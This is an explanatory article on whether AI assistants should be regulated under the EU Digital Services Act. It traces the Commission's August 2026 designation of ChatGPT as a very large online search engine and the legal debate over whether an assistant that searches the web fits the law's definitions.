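# Should AI assistants be regulated as very large online platforms or search engines?

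## What the Digital Services Act regulates and why assistants are hard to place

An AI assistant is software that replies to typed or spoken requests in ordinary language, sometimes after searching the web. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude work in much the same way.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a European Union law on services that carry, store or help users find other people's content. It places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, added ChatGPT to that group as a "very large online search engine", the first assistant to be given such a label. The EU signed the DSA on 19 October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Whether ChatGPT fits the law's categories is a legal question, separate from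 the policy question of whether rules of this kind suit an assistant.

### A ladder of services

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies only to "intermediary services" (Article 2(2)), which handle information that others supply. Article 3(g) lists three kinds of intermediary service.

A mere conduit transmits a user's information across a network or gives the user access to the network. Examples include wireless access points and virtual private networks. A caching service also transmits information, but keeps automatic, temporary copies for the sole purpose of making the onward transmission more efficient. The usual example is a content delivery network, which holds copies of web pages close to the people reading them. A hosting service, such as cloud storage or web hosting, stores information "provided by, and at the request of, a recipient of the service", where "recipient"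 means a person or company using the service.

Article 3(i) defines an online platform, the category above plain hosting, as a hosting service that also spreads its users' information to the public at their request. Social networks and online marketplaces qualify, but email and private messaging do not, because the sender picks a finite set of readers and "the public" means a potentially unlimited number of people. The definition excludes minor features that cannot work without another main service. The recitals, the numbered explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, give the comments section of an online newspaper as a possible example.

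The Digital Services Act adds duties at each tier of service. Every intermediary must name a contact point and state in its terms what limits it puts on users' content. Hosts must also process notices from people who report illegal material. Articles 25 to 28 apply only to online platforms, which must avoid deceptive or manipulative interfaces, label advertisements clearly, explain how their recommendations work, and protect minors.

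The same categories determine when a provider is exempt from liability for illegal content that its users supply. A conduit is exempt if it does not initiate the transmission, choose the receiver, or select or modify the information (Article 4). A host is exempt if it does not know of the illegal content, or removes it promptly once it does (Article 6). This exemption, which lawyers often call a safe harbour, does not cover a provider whose active role gives it knowledge of the information or control over it, or information that comes from the provider itself (Recital 18). Liability is separate from the DSA's other duties (Recital 41), so a company can fall outside the safe harbour and still owe every other duty the DSA sets for its category.

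Two further rules matter for products that mix functions. Under Recital 29, whether a service counts as conduit, caching or hosting "depends solely on its technical functionalities", and authorities must assess this case by case. Under Recital 15, if a company offers some services inside the DSA's scope and some outside it, the DSA applies only to those inside.

### Search engines, which have no rung

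Article 3(j) defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites", or all websites in a particular language, by entering a query on any subject. The query can be a keyword, a voice request, a phrase "or other input". The service "returns results in any format" in which the user can find information related to the request. The phrase "all websites" excludes a search box that covers only one shop or newspaper, and "any format" means that the results need not be a list of links. Much of the argument about assistants depends on these two phrases.

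The Digital Services Act defines a search engine as an intermediary service, but Article 3(g) defines an intermediary service as "one of" conduit, caching and hosting, and does not mention search. Under Recital 28, search engines can use the liability exemptions only to the extent that they qualify as one of the three. Recital 29 gives examples of each kind, but does not include search engines.

In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) trace part of the reason to how the law was drafted. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to list search engines as a separate kind of intermediary with the liability terms of caching services, but the final law left this out. Lorente and Gardhouse, who work at the think tank The Future Society, infer that legislators meant search engines to fit one of the existing kinds, and they choose hosting. Search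 engines store users' queries to improve results, personalise them and target advertising, and Lorente and Gardhouse argue that a person who enters a query implicitly asks for that storage. They acknowledge that scholars have reached no consensus. They cite the legal scholar Botero Arcila (2023), who found that search engines "don't fit squarely" under any heading, though she too thought hosting the most likely.

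The hosting argument is strained by the requirement that information be stored at a user's request. Someone who types a query wants an answer, and storing the query serves the company at least as much as the user. The engine mostly displays content from website owners, whom Recital 77 does not count as active users because they "do not actively engage with the service", so it is hard to describe their pages as information stored at a user's request.

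The gap matters less for the largest search engines, because the top-tier rules explicitly cover them as well as platforms. It still matters for the liability exemption and for the duty to handle notices, which applies to hosts. Articles 25 to 28 bind only "providers of online platforms", so they do not apply to a search engine that is not also a platform, even if it counts as a host.

### The 45 million threshold

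Article 33 reserves the top tier of obligations for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly active users in the EU. The EU set this threshold at about 10% of its population, and the Commission must adjust it if the population changes by 5% or more. According to Recital 76, services with such reach can cause harms to society that differ in scope and impact from those of smaller services. The Commission can designate a service without showing that it has caused harm.

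Since February 2023, Article 24(2) has required each platform and search engine to calculate and publish its average monthly users in the EU at least every six months, based on the preceding six months. A search engine counts someone as a user once they have submitted a query and seen information "indexed and presented on its online interface" (Article 3(q)). Someone who uses both the website and the app should count once where possible, and users count whether or not they are registered.

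Article 33(4) requires the Commission to designate a service that reaches the threshold, after consulting the member state where the provider is established or considering information from that state's regulator. The Commission normally relies on the published figure, but it may use other information. If it does, the company gets ten working days to comment. A company cannot avoid designation by failing to publish its numbers. Designation is not a finding of wrongdoing. The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company, and they end only if the service stays below the threshold for an uninterrupted year.

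Under Article 74, the Commission may fine a provider for breaches up to 6% of its total worldwide turnover in the previous year, or €600 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover. It may also fine a provider up to 1% for giving incorrect or misleading answers to its questions. Designated companies also pay an annual fee towards the cost of supervising them, capped at 0.05% of worldwide net income.

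Before August 2026, the tier held the kinds of service its drafters had in mind. The Commission made its first designations on 25 April 2023, naming 17 platforms and two search engines, according to the Estonian Chamber of Commerce and Industry's *Major digital platforms are designated*. The search engines were Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. The platforms included social networks such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Twitter (now X), shops such as Amazon Store and AliExpress, the Apple and Google app stores, YouTube and Wikipedia. In *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), Amazon asked the EU's General Court to annul its store's designation or, failing that, to strike out particular duties, such as offering recommendations without profiling. The court dismissed the action. By the summer of 2026 the tier had 25 members. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) puts the total at 28 after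 the Commission added ChatGPT, the discussion site Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox on the same day.

### What the top tier must assess and do

The extra duties center on "systemic risk", which the DSA does not define. Article 34(1) instead lists four groups of risk that a provider must examine, whether they stem from the service's design, how it works or how people use it.

Point (a) is the dissemination of illegal content, for instance child sexual abuse material, illegal hate speech or offers of counterfeit goods. Point (b) covers negative effects on fundamental rights, among them human dignity, privacy, data protection, freedom of expression, media pluralism, non-discrimination, the rights of the child and consumer protection. Point (c) covers civic discourse, elections and public security. Point (d) takes in gender-based violence, public health, the protection of minors and serious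 harm to a person's physical or mental well-being; Recital 83 adds interface designs that may encourage addictive behaviour. Points (b) to (d) extend to effects that are merely foreseeable, and Recital 84 tells providers to look also at information that is lawful but contributes to a risk. (Lorente and Gardhouse, like some other commentators, cite the four groups as Article 34(2). That paragraph in fact lists factors, such as recommender systems, content moderation and advertising, that a provider must consider when it assesses the risks.)

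The main duties of the top tier are these:

- **Risk assessment (Article 34):** examine the four groups of risk every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them.
- **Mitigation (Article 35):** take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks found, such as changing the design or adapting algorithms.
- **Audit (Article 37):** pay independent auditors to check compliance at least once a year.
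- **Recommendations (Article 38):** offer at least one option for each recommender system that does not use profiling.
- **Advertising repository (Article 39):** keep a public, searchable archive of advertisements until a year after each last appeared.
- **Data access (Article 40):** give regulators, and researchers whom a national regulator has vetted, data for checking compliance or studying systemic risks.

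Peers (2026), a law professor at Royal Holloway, University of London, also lists a duty to comply with Commission decisions that require a response to a crisis. Under Article 41, the company must have a compliance department independent of its operations.

The drafting shows that platforms were the main concern. Article 3(s) defines a recommender system as one "used by an online platform", and the definition of an advertisement in Article 3(r) also refers to online platforms, although the rules on recommender systems and advertising in Articles 38 and 39 bind search engines too. The copy of the adopted text that the Council of the European Union issued in September 2022 left search engines out of Article 38, but the version in the Official Journal, which has legal force, includes them.

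### How an assistant produces an answer

Suppose a user in Lyon asks ChatGPT whether trains to Turin are running tomorrow. The app sends the question to OpenAI's servers, where software combines it with the earlier conversation and the company's standing instructions. The combined text goes into the model, a neural network trained on an enormous body of writing. Training compresses patterns from that writing into numerical parameters, and the model uses these to produce its output piece by piece, each piece depending on everything before it. It does not look anything up in a library of documents, and as Lorente and Gardhouse note, nobody can attribute what it produces to specific sources. From its parameters alone, the model might generate a plausible sentence about trains to Turin, but those parameters contain nothing about a strike that unions called this morning.

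The model's first output is therefore a search request, perhaps a few words about trains, strikes and the date. Ordinary software outside the model passes the request to a search provider. OpenAI uses outside search companies, along with material that partner publishers supply directly. The software then adds text from the results to the model's input, and the model generates a reply from this longer input. The app shows the reply with links to the pages and stores the exchange so that the user can return to it. If the same user had asked how railway signals work, the model could have answered from its parameters without searching. The system decides whether to search, so users need not choose. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries.

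The DSA regulates services, and an AI assistant is a service built around a model. The model turns text into more text. The service also includes the app, the search step, the stored conversations, the filters that block some requests and any advertising beside the answer. OpenAI can put a new model into the same service, and other companies can build their own services on an OpenAI model. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, separately covers AI systems and general-purpose AI models, with special duties for the developers of the most advanced models. Both laws use the term "systemic risk", but in the AI Act it means risks specific to those models' high-impact capabilities.

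Different parts of the exchange about the trains resemble different services under the DSA. The stored conversation resembles hosting, since the user supplied the question and may want to keep it. The search step resembles a search engine. The sentence that tells the user whether to go to the station is harder to place, because no user or website owner wrote it. Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023 that large generative models fall outside the definition of hosting because users request text and the model produces it. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that the prompts, at least, come from users and are stored at their request. They add that ChatGPT also lets people publish customised versions of the assistant for others to use, which resembles a platform. Under Recital 15, a regulator would apply each set of rules only to the services that fall under it. This is fairly simple when a company runs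 a shop and a cloud business side by side, but harder when an assistant can use several of these functions to produce one paragraph of text. According to Slaughter and May, the Commission responded by calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and designating it as a search engine.

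## How the Commission came to designate ChatGPT

Lawyers had been proposing to classify ChatGPT as a search engine for about three years before the Commission did so. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), who work at the technology policy law firm and consultancy AWO, recall that their 2023 paper set out several ways to bring ChatGPT under the DSA. When they wrote it, OpenAI was about to release a version that could read the live web, and they argued that this would let people search "in principle, all websites", as Article 3(j) requires.

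The Commission first looked at generative AI in services it had already designated, sending formal questions to Google Search, Bing and several social networks in March 2024. Their operators had to assess the risks of the whole service every year, so the law also covered any assistant or image generator built into it. ChatGPT was a separate product with its own website and app, not part of a designated service.

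Even so, the Commission had treated ChatGPT as subject to the DSA's general duties for search engines since 2024, as had OpenAI in its transparency reports, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. OpenAI also published user numbers under Article 24(2), which binds only online platforms and search engines. By the time the designation became news, the company was already acting as though some part of ChatGPT was a search engine. The open questions were whether that part qualified as a very large online search engine and how much of ChatGPT the designation would cover.

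### A number the Commission had to answer

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search feature in October 2024. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* (2025) put the feature's average monthly users at 11.2 million as of 31 October 2024 and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, which was 3.7 million short of the 45 million threshold.

In October 2025 OpenAI published its next user figure, 120.4 million for the six months to 30 September. According to Euronews (2025), OpenAI said the figure counted people in the EU who used ChatGPT's search capability, not all ChatGPT users.

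The German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that ChatGPT would fall under the DSA, but the Commission did not confirm this. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, quoted by GDN Online, confirmed that the published number was above the threshold and said officials were assessing it. He added that large language models could be within the law's scope, but that the Commission had to look at them on a "case-by-case basis".

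In *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?*, Jahangir (2025) reports that the Commission told her a large language model such as ChatGPT "could potentially be in scope" if it formed part of a service that the Commission had designated.

That answer did not fit the case very well. ChatGPT is a service built around a model, and calling it a large language model blurred the distinction on which the DSA depends. ChatGPT was also not part of any designated service, so the Commission's formula, read literally, covered the assistants inside Bing or X but did not address the product that had prompted the question. Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* (2025) called ChatGPT's inclusion in the top tier "hypothetical" because the tool was not strictly a search service.

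The formula could still lead to a designation indirectly. If the Commission designated ChatGPT's search function as a service, the model behind it would be part of a designated service, and the condition would be met. Jahangir saw the Commission's real difficulty as choosing whether to treat search as a service of its own or as one feature of a larger chatbot. The Commission had given some sign of its thinking in a 2025 document, quoted by Lorente and Gardhouse, where it described the legal categories of platform and search engine as "becoming more and more intertwined".

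### Ten months of assessment

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmakers quiz commission over ChatGPT designation under platform rulebook*, reported on 5 December that a cross-party group of members of the European Parliament had also asked the Commission when and how it would designate ChatGPT. The members cited safety concerns and the growing number of users. They wanted to know whether ChatGPT's search and conversation functions were one service or two, and whether treating them as two would leave gaps in the rules.

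Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology policy, replied in writing on 2 February 2026. Without prejudging the outcome, she wrote, the Commission aimed to finish the procedure in the first quarter of the year. Stieffatre's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'* reported her answer, along with comments from an unnamed Commission source who said the process was moving towards designation. The source said ChatGPT resembled a search engine because "it can redirect you to a website, if you request it", and that the conclusion would have been different if OpenAI had built it into a social network, as X has done with its assistant Grok.

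This is the closest anyone at the Commission came to a worked-out reason before the decision, and it is thin. It rests on one thing ChatGPT can do, and does not address how often people ask ChatGPT to do it or what happens to the rest of the product. The comparison with Grok explains the October formula a little better. Officials were evidently sorting assistants by where companies had placed them. An assistant inside a social network would take the network's label, while a standalone assistant needed its own.

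The first quarter ended without a decision. A November 2025 report by PYMNTS, a payments and technology news site, had more accurately predicted that none would come before the middle of 2026. On 27 April OpenAI published a new average of about 159 million. The Commission was still assessing the matter the next day, according to *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026).

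Late in July Bloomberg reported, citing a person familiar with the plan, that a designation could come as soon as August. The Next Web's *ChatGPT is about to become the first AI chatbot* (2026) repeated the report and added Regnier's public statement that a designation was "definitely possible" and could "come sooner or later". OpenAI said it continued to engage positively with the Commission.

The Commission designated ChatGPT about ten months after OpenAI's first figure above the threshold. In the law's first round, it made its designations less than ten weeks after the February 2023 deadline for publishing user numbers. Article 33(4) sets no time limit for designation. For most of the 2023 group, the category was obvious and only the number of users was in doubt. ChatGPT took longer because the Commission had to decide its category, though its user number was clear from the start, at more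 than two and a half times the threshold.

### Two sentences of reasoning

The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026. It gave its reasons in two sentences of a press release, which the European American Chamber of Commerce in New York reprinted as *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. The Commission describes ChatGPT as an AI system that can respond to users' prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and concludes that it is therefore "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine under the DSA".

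The Commission joined the two sentences with "hence" but left out much of the reasoning between them. It did not say what ChatGPT is a hybrid of, which kind of intermediary service it considers a search engine to be, or whether ChatGPT is one service or two, as members of Parliament had asked. Bloomberg's source had spoken of designating ChatGPT's search function, but the press release names ChatGPT without qualification. Vermeulen and Lemoine read the decision as not separating the product's functions. They add that the same was true of Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its private messaging.

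According to the press release, designation gives the Commission powers to investigate the functions behind the service "and, where applicable, any related system". Officials could therefore look beyond the search step, though how far is uncertain. A later section discusses what the designation does not cover.

The full decision might settle some of this, but it is not public. On its page of designated services, updated on 6 November 2026, the European Commission marks the ChatGPT decision "not yet available". Publication may take a long time. The Commission has published the decisions from its first round, but it gives the same note for Pornhub, which it designated in December 2023, and the shopping site Temu, which it designated in May 2024. OpenAI has the text, since the Commission must notify a company of its designation. Everyone else has to rely on the press release, as most published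 commentary on the legal reasoning does.

The Commission says the extra duties begin four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". Some news reports gave an earlier date. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) and Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* both gave the end of November, which is three months from 31 August. Hajdari also wrote that the companies had four months, which would run to the end of December.

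Designation also changed who supervises ChatGPT. OpenAI's European company is in Dublin, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, had been responsible for supervising ChatGPT's compliance with its general duties. The Commission now supervises the service in cooperation with the Irish regulator and has sole responsibility for enforcing the duties that apply only to the top tier.

### Who counts as a user of ChatGPT search

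Every figure in this story counts the users of one function. The table shows how quickly it grew.

| Six months ending | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU | Growth on the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million | n/a |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | 269% |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | 192% |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | 32% |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | 17% |

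The last figure comes from OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, where it publishes its count. The figure appeared after the designation and has no legal effect, but it puts ChatGPT search at more than four times the threshold. If every recipient were a different person, that would be roughly four in ten people in the EU. OpenAI warns against using the number for any purpose other than the DSA.

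The total includes only people who used ChatGPT's search because Article 3(q) covers only people who have seen indexed information. A user in Lyon therefore counts for the month if she asks about tomorrow's trains to Turin and ChatGPT searches the web. If she asks only how railway signals work that month, and ChatGPT answers without searching, she does not count, though she may not notice the difference.

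Since the software decides when to search, OpenAI's count of recipients would rise if engineers set it to search more readily, even if nobody new used ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine call the 159.1 million search users "only a slice" of ChatGPT's users in the EU. Even if most exchanges do not involve search, the search users are probably a large share of the total, because one search is enough to count someone for the month. If the 46% search rate that Lorente and Gardhouse cite applied evenly to everyone, a person who sent five queries in a month would have about a 95% chance of setting off at least one search. Real habits are less even, since some people use ChatGPT only to write or to program, but the share of users who search in a month should still be much higher than the share of queries that involve search. OpenAI's page gives no EU total for ChatGPT as a whole, so nobody outside the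 company can check.

Counting a single function is common practice under the DSA. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, explains that a company may publish user numbers for its regulated function alone if it can distinguish that function from the rest of its service. It warns that companies can use this to lower their numbers, and says that pornography sites have done so to escape scrutiny. The Commission also counts this way for some services. When it designated WhatsApp in January 2026, it relied on the 51.7 million users of Channels, the app's public broadcasting feature, and left out private messages (PPC Land, 2026).

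If a company cannot separate the users of its platform from its other users, the Commission may count them all, as it did with the fashion retailer Zalando. Zalando sells its own stock alongside goods from other sellers, and only the second activity makes it an online platform. It argued before the EU's General Court that too few people used the platform part to justify designation. The court dismissed the case in September 2025, ruling that the Commission was entitled to count all of Zalando's more than 83 million users because the company could not show which of them had seen other sellers' offers. The Commission's list now gives two user figures for Zalando, 74.5 million for retail and 26.8 million for third-party content, and Zalando remains designated.

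OpenAI can in principle easily separate search users from other ChatGPT users, because its software records whether a search took place. The choice between counting search users and counting all users stopped mattering once search alone passed the threshold of 45 million, but it may have mattered earlier. In the six months to March 2025, search had 41.3 million users, and a count of everyone who used ChatGPT might well have passed the threshold. If only search users count, an assistant with many users who seldom trigger a search could stay below the threshold for years, however much people relied on it for advice.

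On the Commission's list, Google Search has 364 million monthly users in the EU, ChatGPT 159.1 million and Bing 119 million. The autumn figure for ChatGPT is about half of Google's. These comparisons need some care, because companies report the numbers themselves and the Commission publishes them without endorsing the methods behind them. OpenAI's count also includes people who didn't set out to search but whose question happened to need the web, whereas people who use Google Search intend to search. The figures are reliable enough to show whether a service has passed the law's threshold of 45 million users, but much less reliable as a measure of market share.

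### OpenAI's response and the courts

OpenAI's public statements suggest that it intends to comply. On the day of the decision, a spokesperson said the company was preparing to meet the additional requirements, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). Its help page describes contact points for authorities and users, a form for reporting illegal content, and transparency reports, but these are general duties that applied before August. The first risk assessment under the heavier rules is not due until the four months are over.

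A company has two months from notification, plus ten days for distance, to ask the General Court to annul its designation. For OpenAI that period ended in November 2026. The press had reported no challenge by early December, but the court publishes notice of new cases some weeks after it receives them, so one filed close to the deadline could still come to light.

The earlier cases would not have encouraged a court challenge by OpenAI. Amazon argued, among other things, that placing large online shops in the top tier breached fundamental rights, and lost. Zalando disputed the count of its users and also lost. OpenAI would have needed a different argument, presumably that an assistant is not a search engine at all. Neither judgment settles that question, but OpenAI would have struggled to make the argument after publishing search engine figures for two years. It could have argued instead that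 only the search function qualifies and that the Commission went too far in naming the whole product, but a company has little reason to bring such a case until the Commission tries to apply the rules to something other than search.

### The assistants that have no label

On 6 November 2026, ChatGPT was the only standalone assistant on the Commission's list, which did not include Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat, Perplexity or Character.AI. Google Search and Bing were on the list, but how far their designations cover the assistants built into them is a separate question.

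The Commission publishes user numbers only for services it has designated, so its list gives no EU figure for any of the six. A company that regards its assistant as neither a platform nor a search engine has no reason to publish its own figure, so the lack of one is not evidence that the assistant is small. OpenAI's case became public only because OpenAI had accepted the duty to count its users. The Commission could use other information about a service's size, but it would first have to decide that the DSA covers that kind of service.

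Officials have not named a next candidate for designation. In August Virkkunen said the Commission "will not hesitate to designate any platform that meets the threshold". Regnier's "case-by-case" remark from the previous autumn also still stands.

In *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* (2026), the British law firm Burges Salmon takes the decision to mean that a chatbot with web search is a search engine. It advises any service with retrieval or recommendation features and a substantial EU presence to think of designation as a matter of "when". The advice suits a law firm's clients, but it overstates the risk for most of them, because under the method OpenAI followed, only users of an assistant's search count towards the threshold, and few assistants are likely to be close to it.

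On the firm's reading, an assistant that searches the web is a search engine whatever its size. Claude, Perplexity and Le Chat can all search the web, so their makers would already owe the general duties that OpenAI has been meeting since 2024, including the six-monthly user count. The Commission said that the three services it designated in August were "already subject to the general obligations" before they entered the top tier. It has not said the same of the other assistants. National regulators would enforce those duties, chiefly in the countries where the companies have their EU bases.

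The official's test of whether the assistant can send someone to a website hardly applies to Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, many of them made by other users. If the DSA covers such a service, the service is more likely to qualify as an online platform than as a search engine. The laws written specifically for chatbots, which a later section covers, are aimed much more directly at companion services like this one.

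### Washington's objections

All three services that the Commission designated on 31 August are American, and the decision came during a dispute with the United States over European rules for technology companies. According to The Irish Times, Washington claims that the EU unfairly targets American companies and violates free speech principles. The Commission answers that its digital laws apply to companies wherever they are based, and it can point to the €550 million fine it imposed in July on AliExpress, a Chinese marketplace.

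The Trump administration used the best-known American phrase in this debate, "novel form of economic extortion", after the Commission fined Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the market power of the largest technology companies. Hajdari reports it in that context and adds that the administration has threatened to retaliate against countries whose digital rules target American companies. The Next Web attaches the phrase to the DSA instead. American objections to the two laws overlap, but the fines did not concern illegal content or systemic risk.

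The Commission's records allow a rough test of the claim that the EU singles out American companies. Nineteen of the 28 designated services belong to American organisations, counting Wikipedia but not Booking.com, a Dutch company with an American parent. The top tier's obligations therefore fall mostly on American organisations, as one would expect when designation depends on size and American services dominate the market. By the end of August 2026, however, the Commission had imposed three fines under the DSA, totalling €870 million, and about 86% of that fell on two marketplaces of Chinese origin, AliExpress (€550 million) and Temu (€200 million). The third fine, of €120 million, was against X, which is appealing.

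The speech objection is harder to answer from past fines, because they don't show how the Commission would treat lawful speech. The fines against AliExpress and Temu concerned the sale of illegal goods, and much of the case against X concerned its archive of advertisements. Yet the top tier's risk assessments also cover lawful material that contributes to a listed risk, such as harm to elections or public health. The Commission has designated ChatGPT, whose text is written by OpenAI's own software, but it has not yet said what it expects OpenAI to do about answers that are legal but harmful.

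ChatGPT may also come under the Digital Markets Act, which lists search engines among the services it covers, but not generative AI. Vermeulen and Lemoine think that a "gatekeeper" designation under that act "no longer looks far-fetched" now that the Commission has called ChatGPT a search engine. The designation would bring duties towards competitors and business users. OpenAI would first have to meet the act's separate tests of size and market position, which they describe as heavier than the Digital Services Act test it has just met.

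## Whether an assistant that searches the web is a search engine in law

The Commission has not published its reading of Article 3(j), the DSA's definition of an online search engine, so most of the argument over whether ChatGPT fits it comes from legal scholars. Under the definition, a search engine must be an intermediary service, let users enter queries to search "in principle, all websites", accept queries on any subject and return results in any format. ChatGPT's search function meets the last three conditions fairly easily. The first is harder to establish, because the DSA's three kinds of intermediary service all handle other people's information, while ChatGPT writes its own answers.

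### The debate since 2023

In *Is it a Platform?*, Botero Arcila (2023), of Sciences Po Law School, made an early case that AI assistants can be search engines in law. She argued that the legal definition allows results in any format, so a service that replies in prose can qualify. She also wrote that many of the risks of language models are risks to the "information ecosystem", and that Europe could start by addressing them with its existing content moderation law.

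In 2023, Hacker and colleagues placed large generative models outside the hosting category. They were writing about the model, while Vermeulen and Lemoine's paper that year dealt with ChatGPT as a product that would soon search the web. Some of the early disagreement therefore came from scholars examining different things. A model without a search tool does not search websites, whatever format the definition allows for results.

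Once ChatGPT's search function had far more than 45 million users in the EU, the debate narrowed to that one product. Two papers published in February 2026 argued for putting it in the top tier. Lorente and Gardhouse called ChatGPT a hybrid of search engine and platform, and read the search engine definition broadly enough to cover answers that ChatGPT gives without searching. Jacob Schaal, Maximilian Lenner and Tunmise Akinyemi, in Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), argued for the search engine label alone, using a "functional" reading in which what a service does for its users matters more than the technology behind it.

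The doubters include Joan Barata, a visiting law professor at Católica University in Porto, whom Jahangir interviewed in October 2025, and Marco Bassini of Tilburg University. In Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026), Bassini and Andrea Palumbo argued that generative AI fits the DSA's categories badly, but that the EU would do well to apply the DSA, or a special regime based on it, anyway. This recommendation is about policy and does not resolve their legal doubts.

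### "In principle, all websites" and "a query on any subject"

ChatGPT cannot reach every website. Publishers can keep their pages out of its search results as they do with Google, using tags in a page's code and a robots.txt file, which gives instructions to the programs that collect web pages. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that the words "in principle" in the legal definition allow for such gaps. They note that Google indexes about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages, and nobody doubts that it is a search engine.

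Article 3(j) defines a search engine by what the service allows users to do, and does not require the provider to own an index. ChatGPT can therefore qualify even though OpenAI depends on outside search companies. One could argue that those companies do the searching and ChatGPT only passes on a request, but DuckDuckGo and Ecosia have long taken results from Bing, and people still use them as search engines.

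A remaining objection is that users of a search engine enter queries "in order to" search, whereas the person in Lyon who asks ChatGPT about tomorrow's trains may only want an answer, and the software decides whether to look at the web. This objection has some force for an individual exchange but not much for the service as a whole. OpenAI advertises a search function, and users can set ChatGPT as their browser's default search engine. Such a service "allows" users to search, even if many of them do so without meaning to.

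The condition about subject matter excludes specialised tools, such as a flight comparison site or a database of court judgments. An assistant that answers only questions about one shop's products would also be excluded. ChatGPT takes questions on almost any subject, and the definition's list of inputs ends with "or other input", which easily covers a long typed prompt. OpenAI's filters refuse some requests, but conventional search engines also withhold some results, so such refusals can hardly take a service outside the definition.

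### "Results in any format"

The history of this phrase favours a broad reading. The EU's 2016 directive on network security defined an online search engine as a service that "returns links". A 2019 regulation on the fair treatment of businesses that use online platforms replaced "links" with "results in any format", and legislators carried that wording into the DSA three years later. *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, which Bassini wrote for Il Sole 24 Ore after the designation, correctly points out that generative AI did not yet play a significant role when the EU settled the categories in 2022. But legislators had already decided that a search engine need not reply with a list of links.

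Barata would separate tools that "purely assist in search activities" from those that deliver "elaborated answers, even if originally based on search". Article 3(j) does not make this distinction, which would be difficult to draw now that Google and Bing put generated summaries above their links. Lorente and Gardhouse cite research showing that Google users who see an AI summary are only about half as likely to click through to a website, so for many people a conventional search already ends with generated text.

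Supporters of the label also cite evidence about clicks, but to make opposite points. Lorente and Gardhouse describe assistants as a gateway to the web and cite 25 million visits that ChatGPT sent to news sites between January and May 2025, up from 1 million a year earlier. Schaal and colleagues worry about publishers' income and cite a finding that chatbots' click-through rates are 95.7% lower than those of traditional search. Both figures can be right, since a service can send many more visitors than it used to and still send few per question. Neither figure settles the legal question, because Article 3(j) requires only that the user can find the information in the results, and a good summary already contains it.

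The phrase "any format" applies only to results, and a result has to come from a search. When ChatGPT explains railway signals from its parameters alone, it has not run a search, so its answer is not a result, whatever its format.

### The chatbot in Recital 119

EU legislators returned to the question in the AI Act, adopted in June 2024. Recital 119 says that companies may provide AI systems as intermediary services, or as parts of them, and that the DSA should be interpreted in a "technology-neutral" way. It gives the example of an online chatbot that searches, in principle, all websites, "then incorporates the results into its existing knowledge" and generates a single output from several sources.

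This is close to what happens with the question about trains to Turin, though it is imprecise on one technical point. The search results are added to the model's input for that conversation, and the model's stored parameters do not change. Barata distinguishes between assisting a search and writing an elaborated answer, but the chatbot in the Turin example does both.

Recitals help to explain a law but do not bind anyone, and this one belongs to a later law than the one it comments on. A court could still give it weight, because the Parliament and the Council adopted both laws less than two years apart. The recital covers a chatbot "to the extent that" it searches the web, so it supports the argument that ChatGPT search is a search engine, but not the broader claim that all of ChatGPT is one, as some who cite it suggest.

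Search Engine Journal reports that a July 2026 competition law decision requires Google to share search data with its rivals, and that chatbots with search functions can qualify for the data if they meet the Digital Markets Act's definition of a search engine. The Act uses the 2019 definition, which begins with "a digital service" where the DSA has "an intermediary service". The decision therefore supports the view that an assistant can perform searches, but it does not address the harder condition of whether an assistant is an intermediary service.

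### "An intermediary service"

ChatGPT fits the DSA's three intermediary categories poorly, and Barata told Jahangir that it "does not seem to fit" any of them. But Botero Arcila and others had found that search engines in general also fit poorly. If a poor fit were enough to exclude a service, Google Search would be excluded too, and the top tier's rules for search engines would apply to nobody. EU courts avoid interpretations that leave a provision without effect. According to Schaal and colleagues, the Commission found both Google Search and Bing to be intermediary services when it designated them. In *Who does the DSA apply to?*, the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán describes very large search engines as "also hosting services".

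Most supporters of the label also classify assistants as hosting services, but their arguments for doing so are not strong. Schaal and colleagues reason that chatbots store users' feedback to tailor later results. By that logic, a tax calculator that remembers its users' entries would be an intermediary. Lorente and Gardhouse report that Botero Arcila drew a parallel with Google's advertising service, AdWords, which the EU's Court of Justice accepted could count as hosting. But advertisers write their advertisements and want Google to keep and display them, whereas someone who asks an assistant about a train doesn't want the question kept and displayed.

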